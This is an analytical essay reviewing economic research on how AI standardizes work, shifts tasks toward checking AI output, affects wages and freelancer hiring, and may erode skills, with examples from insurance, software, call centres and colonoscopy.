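The formula takes the replacement cost as given. *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) derives the employer's position from how firms produce and hire. Its examples come from fast food, warehouses and call centres, not from AI. Warehouse workers, for instance, once had to remember where products were, but now follow directions from a handheld device. Their task has been standardized, meaning that its result no longer depends on who performs it. The paper distinguishes this from automation because people still perform every task.

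In their model, a job consists of many tasks, and the firm has standardized a share *s* of them. The quality of those tasks depends on the firm's technology, *z*. The quality of the rest depends on the worker's know-how in that particular job, ω (omega). The job's output is

A = z^s × ω^(1−s).

Take a firm with good technology (*z* = 10) and two hypothetical workers, one with know-how of 1 and the other with 9.

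| Share of tasks standardized | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Both workers produce more as the firm standardizes, but the stronger one loses nearly all her advantage. A firm with poor technology would not want to standardize, because its system would do the work worse than a capable person.

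Hiring matters because a job remains when its worker leaves. The firm has already bought a machine or built an outlet that someone has to operate, so it has a vacancy to fill. Firms post offers, unemployed people choose where to apply, and better offers draw more applicants. When a firm and an applicant meet, they learn how well she suits the job. The firm hires her if she meets a minimum standard, which is to produce just enough to make it worthwhile for both sides to stop searching.

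As standardization rises, suitability matters less. Firms with good technology lower their standard and fill vacancies sooner, so a vacant job becomes more valuable to them. The average wage at a firm is

wage = U + η(A − U − V),

where *A* is now average output per worker, *U* is the value to the worker of being unemployed and searching, *V* is the value to the firm of having the job vacant, and η (eta) is the worker's share of the gain from a match. This closely resembles the illustration. An employer who can replace someone cheaply has a low *k* in the first formula and a high *V* in the second, and either one lowers pay.

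The least suitable person the firm will accept produces *U* + *V*. The bracketed term is therefore the difference in output between an average recruit and a barely acceptable one, and workers earn a share of that difference on top of *U*. Standardization narrows the difference. If every task were standardized, all recruits would produce the same amount and pay would fall to *U*, no matter how much they produced.

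Standardization does not always lower wages in this model, but Fukui and colleagues prove that it does in firms with very good technology that have already standardized much of the work. In those firms, further standardization also raises output per worker, so a smaller share of output goes to workers. Improving the firm's technology (*z*) without changing standardization (*s*) raises pay, because the firm is keener to fill its jobs and offers more to attract people. A new tool can therefore raise or lower wages depending on whether it improves the firm's technology or makes workers' know-how matter less, and an AI system could plausibly do both.

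### Large American firms since 1980

Fukui and colleagues use the model to explain why the largest American employers, which used to pay far more than small ones, have lost some of that pay advantage even as their share of the workforce has grown. In most models of employer power, a firm has to raise pay to grow, but a standardizing firm can grow without doing so because it becomes less selective.

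They set the model to match firm sizes and pay in the early 1980s, with every firm starting at *s* = 0.5. Then they let firms pay to standardize further. They chose the cost so that the employment share of firms with at least 10,000 workers would rise by 4.3 percentage points, as it did between 1980 and 2023. The results for those firms were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks standardized | 0.50 | about 0.63 |
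| Pay premium over the smallest firms | over 50% | about 30% |
| Average wage | – | down about 8% |
| Output per worker | – | up more than 25% |
| Cost of hiring someone | – | down nearly 40% |

Smaller firms hardly standardized, and their wages rose slightly. The wage cut at the large firms follows from the formula. With the values Fukui and colleagues use, workers receive *U* plus 37% of average output when *s* is 0.5, and *U* plus 28% when *s* is 0.63. A 25% rise in output does not make up for the smaller share, since 28% of 125 is 35, which is less than 37% of 100.

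The actual premium fell further, from almost 60% in the 1980s to about 20% in the 2010s, so the model reproduces roughly half of the decline. But nobody measured the rise in standardization. The starting value of 0.5 is a convention, and 0.63 is the value that makes the model match the growth of large firms. In *Discussion of “The Commoditization of Labor”*, the economist Seula Kim (2026) asks for direct evidence that large firms have standardized more and that their pay premium fell most for routine work. Kim also suggests other possible causes of the decline, such as better working conditions that substitute for pay, or technology that makes workers easier to monitor.

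Fukui and colleagues offer some evidence on hiring costs. In surveys by the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, firms with more than 5,000 employees typically spent about a third as much to recruit someone as firms with fewer than 100. A separate estimate, which divides an industry's spending on human resources staff by its number of hires, is $71 per hire in hotels and restaurants and $732 in health care and social assistance. These figures fit the model, but they compare firms and industries in recent years and don't show that standardizing work made hiring cheaper. Large firms may also spend less because they are better known. And the survey figures include advertising, agency fees and recruiters' pay, but not training, which is the cost AI seems most likely to cut.

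Kim's other main concern is the assumption that jobs survive when workers leave. Fukui and colleagues test it by letting unfilled jobs disappear almost at once. Wages still fall with standardization, but output per worker falls too, and workers' share of output rises. Higher output with lower pay therefore depends on jobs outlasting the workers who leave them. That assumption is reasonable for a checkout, a delivery route or an insurance file that a person must sign, but it fits poorly when a firm created the post for one person.

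The model also leaves out training, and workers in it never quit for better offers. Kim points out that easier replacement could raise turnover, and that frequent replacement may be costly even if each one is cheap. Whether higher turnover cancels the saving depends on how far the cost of each replacement falls. The hypothetical insurer in the first section cut the cost of losing an assessor from $54,000 to about $2,300, so departures would have to become more than twenty times as common before it spent as much as before. An employer that cut training only from a year to nine months could easily lose its saving to higher turnover.

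### When employers compete for workers

The wage of 76 in the illustration assumes that the worker's best option elsewhere is still worth 40. But if AI makes her more productive for one employer, it probably makes her more productive for others too, and they may bid for her. If her best option elsewhere rose to 58, her wage would return to 85. Simpler jobs could also help her, because she can change employers more easily when they all need less specialised knowledge.

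Fukui and colleagues accept this argument. McDonald's can threaten to replace its workers, but the workers can threaten to leave for Burger King. When all firms in the model are alike, these threats cancel out. Workers receive the same share of output at any level of standardization, so their average pay rises in proportion to output. Their overall share falls only if standardization is uneven, with the most technologically advanced firms standardizing more. In the model they do, because they gain the most from it.

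It is unclear whether AI will spread evenly across employers. Nearly every employer can buy a chatbot subscription, which resembles the case where the threats cancel. A system that an insurer builds from its own decades of claims data is closer to the uneven case, because an assessor who leaves cannot take its benefits to a competitor.

A model with full competition gives a much more hopeful forecast. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) assume that each worker earns exactly what she adds to output, after the cost of any machines. In their model, AI can help people do a task faster, take the task over, or lower the skill it requires. They call the last effect "simplification". Like standardization, it narrows the gap between stronger and weaker workers.

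Althoff and Reichardt estimated how skills affect pay from a survey that has followed Americans' careers since 1979. A worker whose skill in one area is one level below what a task requires, on a seven-point scale, is about 4% less productive at it. They used language models to rate what AI could do to each task. In their model, if AI progresses at a moderate pace, average wages rise by 28% and the ratio of high pay (the 90th percentile) to low pay (the 10th) falls by 24%. Task simplification accounts for the narrower gap, because it lets less skilled people compete for jobs that were once closed to them. But it lowers average wages by about 3%, because people who do easier tasks learn less.

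The average gain shrinks from 28% to 0.3% when Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of learning and reorganising to use AI, which they put at around a quarter of a worker's output. Pay differences still narrow by 15%.

Even with full competition, the simplified occupations that gain the most workers in the model are often those whose relative pay drops most, as happened to Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks. Althoff and Reichardt see signs of this in radiology. Between 2016 and 2024, the number of radiologists grew by 23% and their pay by 30%, while the average occupation grew by 10% and its pay by 37%. However, radiologists' pay may have lagged for other reasons, and the figures don't show that AI made the work easier.

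The two models differ largely because of what each leaves out. Althoff and Reichardt assume that employers cannot hold pay below the value a worker adds, so their model could not show workers losing bargaining power. Fukui and colleagues assume that workers start out with equal general ability, so nobody in their model enters an occupation they previously lacked the skill for.

### People who could not get the job before

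Easier entry helps newcomers, such as the shop worker who joined the insurer, and they can gain more than other workers lose. If a newcomer in the illustration previously earned 60, she gains 16 by taking the job at 76, while the worker who used to earn 85 loses 9.

Althoff and Reichardt find that the lowest-skilled workers gain the most. They estimate that AI would benefit current workers as much as a permanent raise of 15% to 45%, after allowing for the cost of changing occupations. Fukui and colleagues find that standardization makes jobs at the most advanced firms so much easier to get that they are more worth applying for, even though they pay less.

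The newcomer's longer-term prospects are less clear. Kim calls it an open question whether commoditization benefits society, and notes that it may hold back workers' learning and careers. Althoff and Reichardt partly account for this, since skills fall on average in their model, but still find that workers benefit overall.

### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for commoditization on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short contracts. They collected profiles in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 freelancers who had won at least one contract in 2022 and had a recorded line of work. They counted the contracts each one won in each quarter from the start of 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, to March 2026. These freelancers won 2.26 million contracts in that period.

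Siddiq and Zhang group the information Upwork clients can see before hiring a freelancer into self-presentation (job title, description and skill tags), credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio), reputation (ratings, feedback and badges) and the posted hourly rate. They treat everything except the rate as a signal of human capital, meaning a person's skill and experience.

Their method has three steps.

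1. They converted the text into numbers with a language model, so that similar profiles received similar numbers. For each quarter, they used these numbers and the hourly rate to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win. The predictions explained about a third of the variation.
2. They calculated how much each kind of information raised or lowered a freelancer's predicted contracts relative to the average. Because the kinds overlap (people with good credentials often have good ratings), they made predictions with all 16 possible combinations and averaged the difference each kind made. These averages are called Shapley values.
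3. They used difference-in-differences to compare how the contributions changed after ChatGPT in more and less exposed lines of work. Exposure here means what AI could do: the share of tasks that a language model alone could cut to half the time without loss of quality. Translation scored highest, while audio production scored zero.

The table compares the most exposed lines of work with unexposed ones.

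| Change relative to unexposed work | Whole period after ChatGPT | Final year (to March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of human-capital signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Gap in contracts between strong and weak profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Gap in contracts between expensive and cheap freelancers | −3.2% (not statistically significant) | −7.9% |

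Siddiq and Zhang measure each contribution in predicted contracts, and the contributions must add up to predicted demand. When demand in exposed work falls by 7%, they must therefore fall by about the same amount in total, so the 7.8% figure does not mean that profiles became 7.8% less accurate as a guide to who gets hired. The study adds a breakdown of the fall. The contributions of self-presentation, credentials and reputation each fell by between 2% and 3%, while price's contribution rose.

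A larger role for price could mean that clients had begun to treat a high rate as a sign of quality. Siddiq and Zhang checked who was getting the work and found that cheaper freelancers won more of it relative to expensive ones, though this was clear only in the final year. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes this as a 7.9% increase in contracts won by cheaper freelancers, but the estimate is of a narrowing gap between the two groups. The gap could narrow even if cheaper freelancers won fewer contracts than before, as long as the drop was larger for expensive ones.

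As a check, Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among 102 lines of work 2,000 times. No shuffle matched the main pattern, in which all three human-capital contributions fell and price's contribution rose. The gap results held up less well. For each gap, more than a third of the shuffles produced a change at least as large as the observed one over the whole period. For the final year, the figures were 17% for the profile gap and 12% for the price gap, although only 0.5% of shuffles matched both at once. The evidence that clients favoured cheaper freelancers is suggestive at best.

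The data have other limits. Siddiq and Zhang reconstructed reputation quarter by quarter, but the rest of each profile comes from a single snapshot in 2026, and a client in 2021 may have seen something different. The posted rates come from the same snapshot, though they closely track what the same people charged before ChatGPT. Freelancers who had closed their accounts are missing, and AI may have affected them most. The exposure scores are also questionable, since software developers score 0.05 and graphic designers zero, even though AI tools now write code and generate images.

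Siddiq and Zhang could not see the job postings either. If clients who once ordered full translations now ask only for a quick check of machine output, they might reasonably choose someone cheaper. The work would then have been downgraded without translators becoming more equal in ability.

Freelance clients also have less at stake in bargaining than employers do. A client with a single document to translate has no lasting job to fill and loses little if one freelancer turns down the work. The study can therefore test whether demand has come to depend less on who does the work, but not whether employers use that to hold down pay. It doesn't show that freelancers' rates fell, and detecting any effect on employees' pay would require payroll and survey data.

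### Equal ability or unreadable applications?

Clients might also stop paying extra for an impressive profile because AI can write one for anybody. Freelancers would then differ as much as ever, but clients would find it harder to tell them apart.

Cover letters have lost value in this way. In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a competitor of Upwork, gave some of its paying members a button that writes a letter tailored to the job. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) measured tailoring by how closely a letter's vocabulary matched the job post. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the button, since employers could not tell which were which. Employers turned to the site's reputation score instead, and its correlation with hearing back rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no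 change in what freelancers asked for or earned in the first five months.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimated how losing this signal could by itself affect hiring and wages. In coding jobs on the same site, where bids ran from $30 to $250, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored used to improve a freelancer's chances as much as bidding $26 less. They then modeled that market without the information in the letters, leaving everyone's ability unchanged. In the model, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Able freelancers tended to charge more, and without a credible letter they could not show that they were worth it.

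This looks much like commoditization, although the freelancers in the simulation are as unequal as before. Signals that AI cannot easily produce can help distinguish commoditization from a loss of trust in written claims. If only written claims had lost credibility, clients should rely more on degrees, past jobs and ratings, as Cui and colleagues found for reputation. Siddiq and Zhang found instead that credentials and reputation lost weight along with self-presentation, and they take this as a sign of something broader than writing becoming easier.

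It is their best argument against the rival explanation, but the two studies are hard to compare. Cui and colleagues look at how employers chose among applicants for web programming and internet marketing work over a few months of 2023. Siddiq and Zhang cover more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and their measure had to fall somewhere when demand fell. Reputation may have gained value in 2023 and lost it later, or the different methods may explain the different results.

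The quality of the finished work would be better evidence. Clients who choose cheaper freelancers should be just as satisfied with the work if AI has evened out ability, but disappointed more often if AI has only made profiles harder to read. Experiments in which AI helps novices most make equal satisfaction plausible for some tasks, but none of these hiring studies compares the work that cheap and expensive freelancers delivered.

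Poor signals may also be easier to fix, because employers and able workers both want better ones. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) found in a hiring experiment that recruiters strongly favoured applicants with AI skills, even when the applicants had only claimed to have them, and that a short AI course could make up for the lack of a bachelor's degree. AI also does not always make applications less informative. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites a study in which an older kind of writing software increased hiring by making résumés clearer.

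The distinction matters most for people who already have jobs. A manager who has worked with someone for two years doesn't need a cover letter to know how good she is, so weaker signals should mainly hurt job applicants and freelancers. AI that made workers truly interchangeable would also weaken the position of long-serving employees.

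## What do people do at work once AI takes over some of their tasks?

How easily a worker can be replaced depends on which tasks she does, and AI can change those tasks. When an AI system starts drafting a claims assessor's decisions, she may spend the time saved checking the drafts or handling claims the system can't. She may also do more of her existing tasks, such as phoning claimants, or take on work that nobody did before. A newcomer could probably learn in three weeks to approve drafts that are nearly always right, but handling only disputed claims may require more experience than the old job did.

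### What workers report

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. The standard US database of occupations lists about 2,000 work activities, too many to ask anyone about, so each worker saw only the ten most important tasks in their occupation. They reported which of these tasks they did, and which of those they regularly used AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers were using generative AI in their jobs.

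Workers in most occupations used AI, but more than half of the people doing a task used it in fewer than 3% of tasks. The highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. The task explained only about 11% of the variation in who used AI, while the task and the individual together explained 44%. About a third of insurance claims clerks used AI at all, so one clerk may spend her day reviewing AI drafts while another still writes her own.

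An earlier abstract of the study by Bick and colleagues reported that workers in some occupations use AI mainly for high-expertise work, while workers in others use it mainly for low-expertise work. On Autor and Thompson's account, that difference should push pay in opposite directions in the two groups of occupations. But Bick and colleagues measured which tasks people use AI for, not what they do with any time they save, and they leave how work shifts between tasks to future research.

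Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports another survey, of more than 2,000 Americans. Among employed people who used AI for work, 27% said it had replaced some of their existing tasks, and 21% said it had created new ones. Some of the new tasks may be checking the AI's output.

Workers may also have less spare time to reallocate than one would expect. In a later survey of 1,106 employed adults, Epoch AI found that workers saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work. Even where AI did most or all of the work, they saved time on only 53% of tasks.

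### From doing the work to supervising it

For *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied the same question from inside companies. Between 2023 and 2025, their team at the MIT Industrial Performance Center did dozens of interviews at more than twenty companies in health care and life sciences; retail; finance, insurance and real estate; and manufacturing. The team also met with more than 50 organisations. Google and the Siegel Family Endowment paid for the work.

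In all four groups, people were moving from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Doctors and nurses in the Mass General Brigham hospital network, for instance, tried a tool that drafts replies to patients' online messages, so they could edit replies instead of writing them from scratch. An insurer planned to have the field agents who assess the risk of insuring a property review an AI summary instead of searching through manuals themselves. In human resources departments, software answered the common questions and passed the unusual ones to staff.

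Other people took on new work. A mechanical engineer at a large manufacturer had tried to learn programming from online forums, where people were rude to him. With an AI coding tool, he could program the electronics in his own prototypes. Auditors, who used to examine a sample of a client's records, could use AI to search all of them for anomalies. Armstrong and Shah doubt that this saves time, but it could improve audits.

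Some of the time AI saves could also go toward shorter working days. Doctors had been doing so much paperwork at night that hospitals called it "pajama time", and nurses at one hospital system often got home late because handing over patients at the end of a shift took so long. The hospitals brought in AI note-taking and summaries partly to shorten those hours. However, a financial company worried that its teams were collaborating less. Staff who could ask an AI system what a colleague would probably say had less reason to ask the colleague.

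These interviews are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size. Most of the people interviewed were managers, not the workers whose jobs had changed, and some described plans rather than changes already made. Nobody recorded how many hours moved from one task to another. Most of the companies were also large and long-established, and a newer competitor might organise the work differently.

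When a worker moves from doing tasks to supervising them, that does not by itself show that the job has been downgraded. Armstrong and Shah point out that people who oversee nuclear plants tend to have interesting, well-paid jobs, while people who oversee automated factory equipment are often paid less. They found no consistent effect of generative AI on the skill that jobs required.

Whether an AI tool lowered or raised the skill a job required depended heavily on the problem the company wanted to solve. Some tools lowered it by helping newcomers do unfamiliar work, such as repairing a machine they had never seen before. An example of a job that came to require more skill is at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, where staff assembled applications for regulatory approval from material that many experts had written. A novice could do that job by asking experts she trusted. If an AI system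 writes the draft, she can't tell whether it is right, so the company needs someone who already knows what a good application looks like.

### When the job becomes checking

Trattner (2026) argues in *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* that AI has made it easy to produce things, but that a person still has to spend time checking them. One of his examples is VG, Norway's largest newspaper, which in 2023 published an AI-written summary saying that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. Haaland had posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the AI had misread a word. At the newspapers Trattner works with, the journalists kept their jobs, but an editor now has the extra task of reading every summary before publication.

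He noticed the same thing in his own work. He used to write three to five versions of a grant proposal, but with an AI assistant he went through more than a hundred and spent most of his time verifying them. He expects better tools to make the problem worse, because an editor who finds no mistakes for a month will stop reading closely and then miss an important one.

Beyond these cases, Trattner cites a poll from Founder Reports, a business website, in which 57% of managers said they had fixed or redone work by a colleague who relied too heavily on AI. Among all workers the figure was 45%. According to the press release, which the radio station Q92.3 carried, the survey covered 2,078 employed American adults in April 2026 through the online research platform Prolific. Founder Reports' follow-up article, *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload*, puts the figure at 38% for staff who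 manage nobody and 63% for vice-presidents and top executives.

The title of that article claims more than these figures support. In the poll, a manager who rewrote a single memo counts the same as one who repairs AI-generated reports every afternoon. Managers also corrected their colleagues' work before AI, and they see more of it than other staff do, so some of the gap would exist anyway. The question was about fixing co-workers' work, which is different from having a job that consists of checking AI output. The poll shows that rework is common, but not whether managers have more work than before or whether checking takes up much of anyone's week.

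There is better evidence that people do most checking themselves. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, only 8% of people who check documents for accuracy or compliance used AI for this. A widely used measure of what AI could do would have predicted 28%. The survey doesn't show whether AI wrote the documents, or whether people check more of them than they used to.

It is also unclear how thoroughly people check AI output. In the Founder Reports survey, 77% of workers said they reviewed a colleague's work more carefully when they knew AI was involved. Yet workers told Epoch AI that they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked only 5%. The low rate of rework could mean that most of the output was good, or that people approved it without checking carefully.

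### Skilled and nominal checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, offer a model of when a sensible worker will check and when she won't bother. She can do a task by hand, or hand it to an AI system and decide how much effort to put into verifying the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. When she uses the AI, the chance that the task ends well is

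*a* + (1 − *a*) × *f* × *h*

Here *a* is the chance the AI gets the task right, *f* is the share of the AI's errors she finds, and *h* is the chance she succeeds doing the task by hand. The share of errors she finds depends on her effort and her ability as a checker.

The worker weighs her effort against what success and failure mean to her. Her employer has more at stake in the result and bears less of the burden of her effort, so a choice that is good for her may be bad for the employer. Huang and colleagues call a worker's value to the employer her "quality" and count her as qualified if it reaches a set threshold.

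The table applies the values from the paper's illustration to two hypothetical workers. The AI succeeds 65% of the time, people succeed 75% of the time, and the threshold is 6.4. Carla works quickly but is bad at spotting the AI's errors, while Dev is slow but good at spotting them.

| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Effort cost of doing the task by hand | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| AI errors found at full effort | 23% | 67% |
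| Best choice for the worker | accept AI output unchecked | use AI and check with moderate effort |
| Success rate without AI | 75% | 75% |
| Success rate with AI | 65% | 79% |
| Value to employer without AI | 6.75 | 6.30 |
| Value to employer with AI | 4.90 | 8.13 |

Carla was above the threshold before AI and falls below it afterwards. Doing the task by hand would raise her chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1.4 to her, but it would take 2.5 in effort. Checking would find too few errors to be worth the trouble, so she isn't being lazy or overconfident when she does neither. Even if her employer could make her check with full effort, her value would reach only about 6.1, so the employer would do better if she went back to working by hand. Dev moves the other way, from just below the threshold to well above it.

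Before AI, Dev and Carla were about equally valuable to their employer. With an AI that makes frequent mistakes, Dev is more valuable by over three points, because the job now rewards an ability that it didn't use before. The employer would therefore lose a lot by replacing Dev with Carla. This conflicts with the third premise of the downgrading argument, that more people can do the work that remains.

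The result changes if the AI succeeds 99% of the time and everything else stays the same. Neither worker then gains enough from checking its work to do any. Both are worth about 13.7 to the employer, who has no reason to prefer one over the other. Trattner's bored editor is in much the same position. Her employer may still want a person to take responsibility for the result, but almost anybody could do that.

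The model covers one worker and one task, and can't show how many real jobs resemble either case. For jobs that consist of checking a machine's work, it suggests comparing how many errors experienced people and newcomers catch. If experienced people catch many more, and those errors matter to the employer, checking is skilled work. If both groups catch about the same number, the employer has little reason to pay extra for experience.

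### Software engineering

Software engineers were among the first to use AI heavily. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 79% of software developers used it at work. Programmers also leave detailed records of their work, so researchers don't have to rely on them to remember it.

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to study about 187,000 developers. GitHub had given free access to its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to people working on highly ranked open-source projects. The study compared developers with and without free access, before and after Copilot's launch. MIT Sloan reports that access to Copilot cut project management activity by 24.9%. Developers shifted towards writing code, and they worked more on their own and less with others. The changes were larger for less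 able developers.

In this case, AI gave people more time for the central part of their job. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025) notes that open-source developers prefer to spend their time writing code.

But the records end in July 2024, and programmers can now give a whole task to an AI agent, which writes the code. A friend of Trattner's who runs software teams told him that engineers now routinely generate code, verify it and test it, and that some call the job boring. If that is typical, agents may have reversed the earlier shift and moved programmers' time from writing code to inspecting it. Open-source developers also have more say over how they spend their time than most employees do. An employer may respond to faster coding by assigning more projects instead of more enjoyable ones.

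Armstrong and Shah saw some signs of this. Some engineers said they could produce a week's work in a fraction of the time. Several organisations planned to use the time saved for backlogged projects, which would keep the engineers busy without changing their jobs. At one retailer, a team got only six weeks to build a prototype, far less than it was used to. Tighter deadlines can absorb the time AI saves, although one prototype is little evidence of how often that happens.

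The work left to experienced engineers probably needs more expertise on average. AI can take over unit tests, which check that small parts of a program work. One engineering director told the MIT team he dreaded them. People still have to decide what to build and recognise when code that looks correct will fail in use. Ravindran and colleagues class senior software engineering as a job that people still drive, with AI as a tool.

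Junior engineers are in a weaker position, as Autor and Thompson expected. Armstrong and Shah link AI tools to slower hiring of junior engineers but could not tell whether employers were responding to what the tools already did or to what they expected the tools to do.

Senior engineers keep their advantage only while they catch problems the agents miss. Code is easier to test automatically than a legal argument or a medical note. If agents learn to find and repair nearly all of their own mistakes, reviewing their code will resemble the 99% case, in which it hardly matters who does the checking. Engineers would then depend on other skills, such as understanding what a customer needs.

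### Customer service

Customer service workers, unlike programmers, often have no say in whether AI takes over part of their job. An AI system may answer the phone first and pass on only the calls it can't resolve. Ravindran and colleagues describe this in Indian call centres, where voice systems increasingly handle password resets, order queries and payment reminders. Such a system costs 4 to 9 rupees a minute, according to industry price guides, compared with 8 to 20 for a human agent. People still take calls that raise several problems at once or in which the customer switches between languages.

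Surveys can easily miss this kind of change. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, only 30% of customer service representatives said they used generative AI, about half the share that the usual measure of AI exposure predicts. Confidentiality rules and fixed procedures may explain some of the gap. But a representative whose easy calls all go to a bot could truthfully say that she doesn't use AI, even though it has changed what she does all day.

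In a hypothetical call centre, each agent spends 420 minutes a day on calls. Simple calls take 4 minutes and hard ones take 14.

| | Before AI | After AI takes the simple calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calls per agent | 42 | 0 |
| Hard calls per agent | 18 | 30 |
| Total calls per agent | 60 | 30 |
| Minutes on calls | 420 | 420 |

She works the same hours and takes half as many calls, but the number of difficult calls has risen by two-thirds. She also no longer gets the easy calls that used to give her a rest between the difficult ones. Whether she finds this worse depends on why the calls are hard. A complicated delivery problem may be more interesting than a password reset, but thirty angry customers a day could be exhausting.

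If the centre had 100 agents, together they took 1,800 hard calls a day, which 60 agents could now handle. As at the insurer, the other 40 will keep their jobs only if there is more work for them. IKEA, for example, retrained call-centre staff to sell interior design by video.

The remaining calls need more expertise than the old mix of easy and hard calls did. Autor and Thompson's reasoning implies that losing only the easy calls should, if anything, support pay. Ravindran and colleagues list "escalation specialist" among the new occupations that AI is creating. They also describe companies that automated too much, saw quality fall and brought people back, as the payments company Klarna did. When that happens, some of the simple calls go back to human workers too.

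In some of the companies that Armstrong and Shah studied, representatives had begun to oversee a bot's conversations with customers instead of talking to customers themselves. At one technology company, a language model sorted incoming questions and a simpler program sent a fixed answer to each type. Managers didn't trust the language model to write the answers because they couldn't predict what it would say. It matters less which representative oversees a conversation when more of it is settled in advance.

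AI can also coach customer service workers during calls. Early studies of customer service, writing and consulting found that less skilled or less experienced workers gained the most from AI's help. An employer could use one system to handle the simple calls and another to guide a recent recruit through the hard ones. The recruit would take only difficult calls, but the job might need less expertise than before because the AI would already have worked out the answer, which would be the hardest part of each call.

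## Do workers lose skills, or fail to gain them, when AI does the work?

A call-centre recruit whose AI system supplies the answer on every hard call may learn from those answers or only pass them on. After two years, she could be ready for a more senior job or no closer to one than when she started. Workers who were already skilled when the AI arrived may instead forget what they knew.

At the hypothetical insurer, an assessor who judged claims for ten years before the AI system came can move to a better job as long as she can still judge them unaided. If that ability fades, she has less to offer other employers and less bargaining power with her own, though she could probably regain the skill with practice. A newcomer who joined after three weeks' training never had it. Unless she learns to judge claims by approving the AI's drafts, she will be no better able to move up after five years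 than after one. If she does learn from them, perhaps faster than the old trainees learned from their supervisors, the operator role becomes a way into better work.

Brookings' *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* points out that people are more likely to move into better-paid occupations that share skills with their current job, so what a job teaches affects workers' chances of moving up. But being able to do a task unaided helps only if the better job requires it. A taxi driver who never learned the streets may lose nothing if every other driving job provides satellite navigation.

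### Doctors who had the skill already

Direct evidence of skill loss is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found only one study that measured it. Medical researchers call this skill loss "deskilling", which is different from job deskilling. The study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyse the camera's video and mark anything suspicious on the screen.

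*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a drop remained after the study adjusted for other factors.

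The study did not assign AI use at random, so the season, the mix of patients or an existing trend could explain some of the fall in detection. In the second period, the doctors used AI for some patients and not for others, and *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) notes that the study does not fully describe how patients ended up in the group without it. If the centres tended to use AI on patients who were more likely to have growths, detection among the rest would fall even if the doctors were still as good at spotting growths.

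The doctors may also have changed their habits without losing any ability. In an earlier experiment, endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to mark growths may search less carefully when it is off, and may go back to searching properly after learning that she missed something. But Catrinescu observes that three months is too short for most missed growths to be discovered.

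A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more.

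| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues estimate that the less experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were only 3% higher in the last phase than before AI. Without that adjustment, the group appears to have kept more than half of its improvement, mostly because three of its seven doctors, who had found polyps less often than the others from the start, each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

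The trial can't rule out skill loss either. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had given these doctors no measurable help, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The Norwegians had also stopped using AI by the last measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the effect wears off after people stop using AI.

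In a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection of growths without AI held steady over three years after AI arrived, and the doctors who were already good at finding growths improved faster. But doctors' skills can change over three years for many other reasons.

None of these endoscopists had fully become an operator, because they still handled the camera and decided what to remove. A translator who post-edits all day may go months without translating a page from scratch, so she could lose more skill than they did. Airline pilots are closer to the translator's position. By 2013, automation had weakened their manual flying so much that, as Trattner recalls, US regulators asked airlines to give them more practice at it.

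### Programmers who had to learn something new

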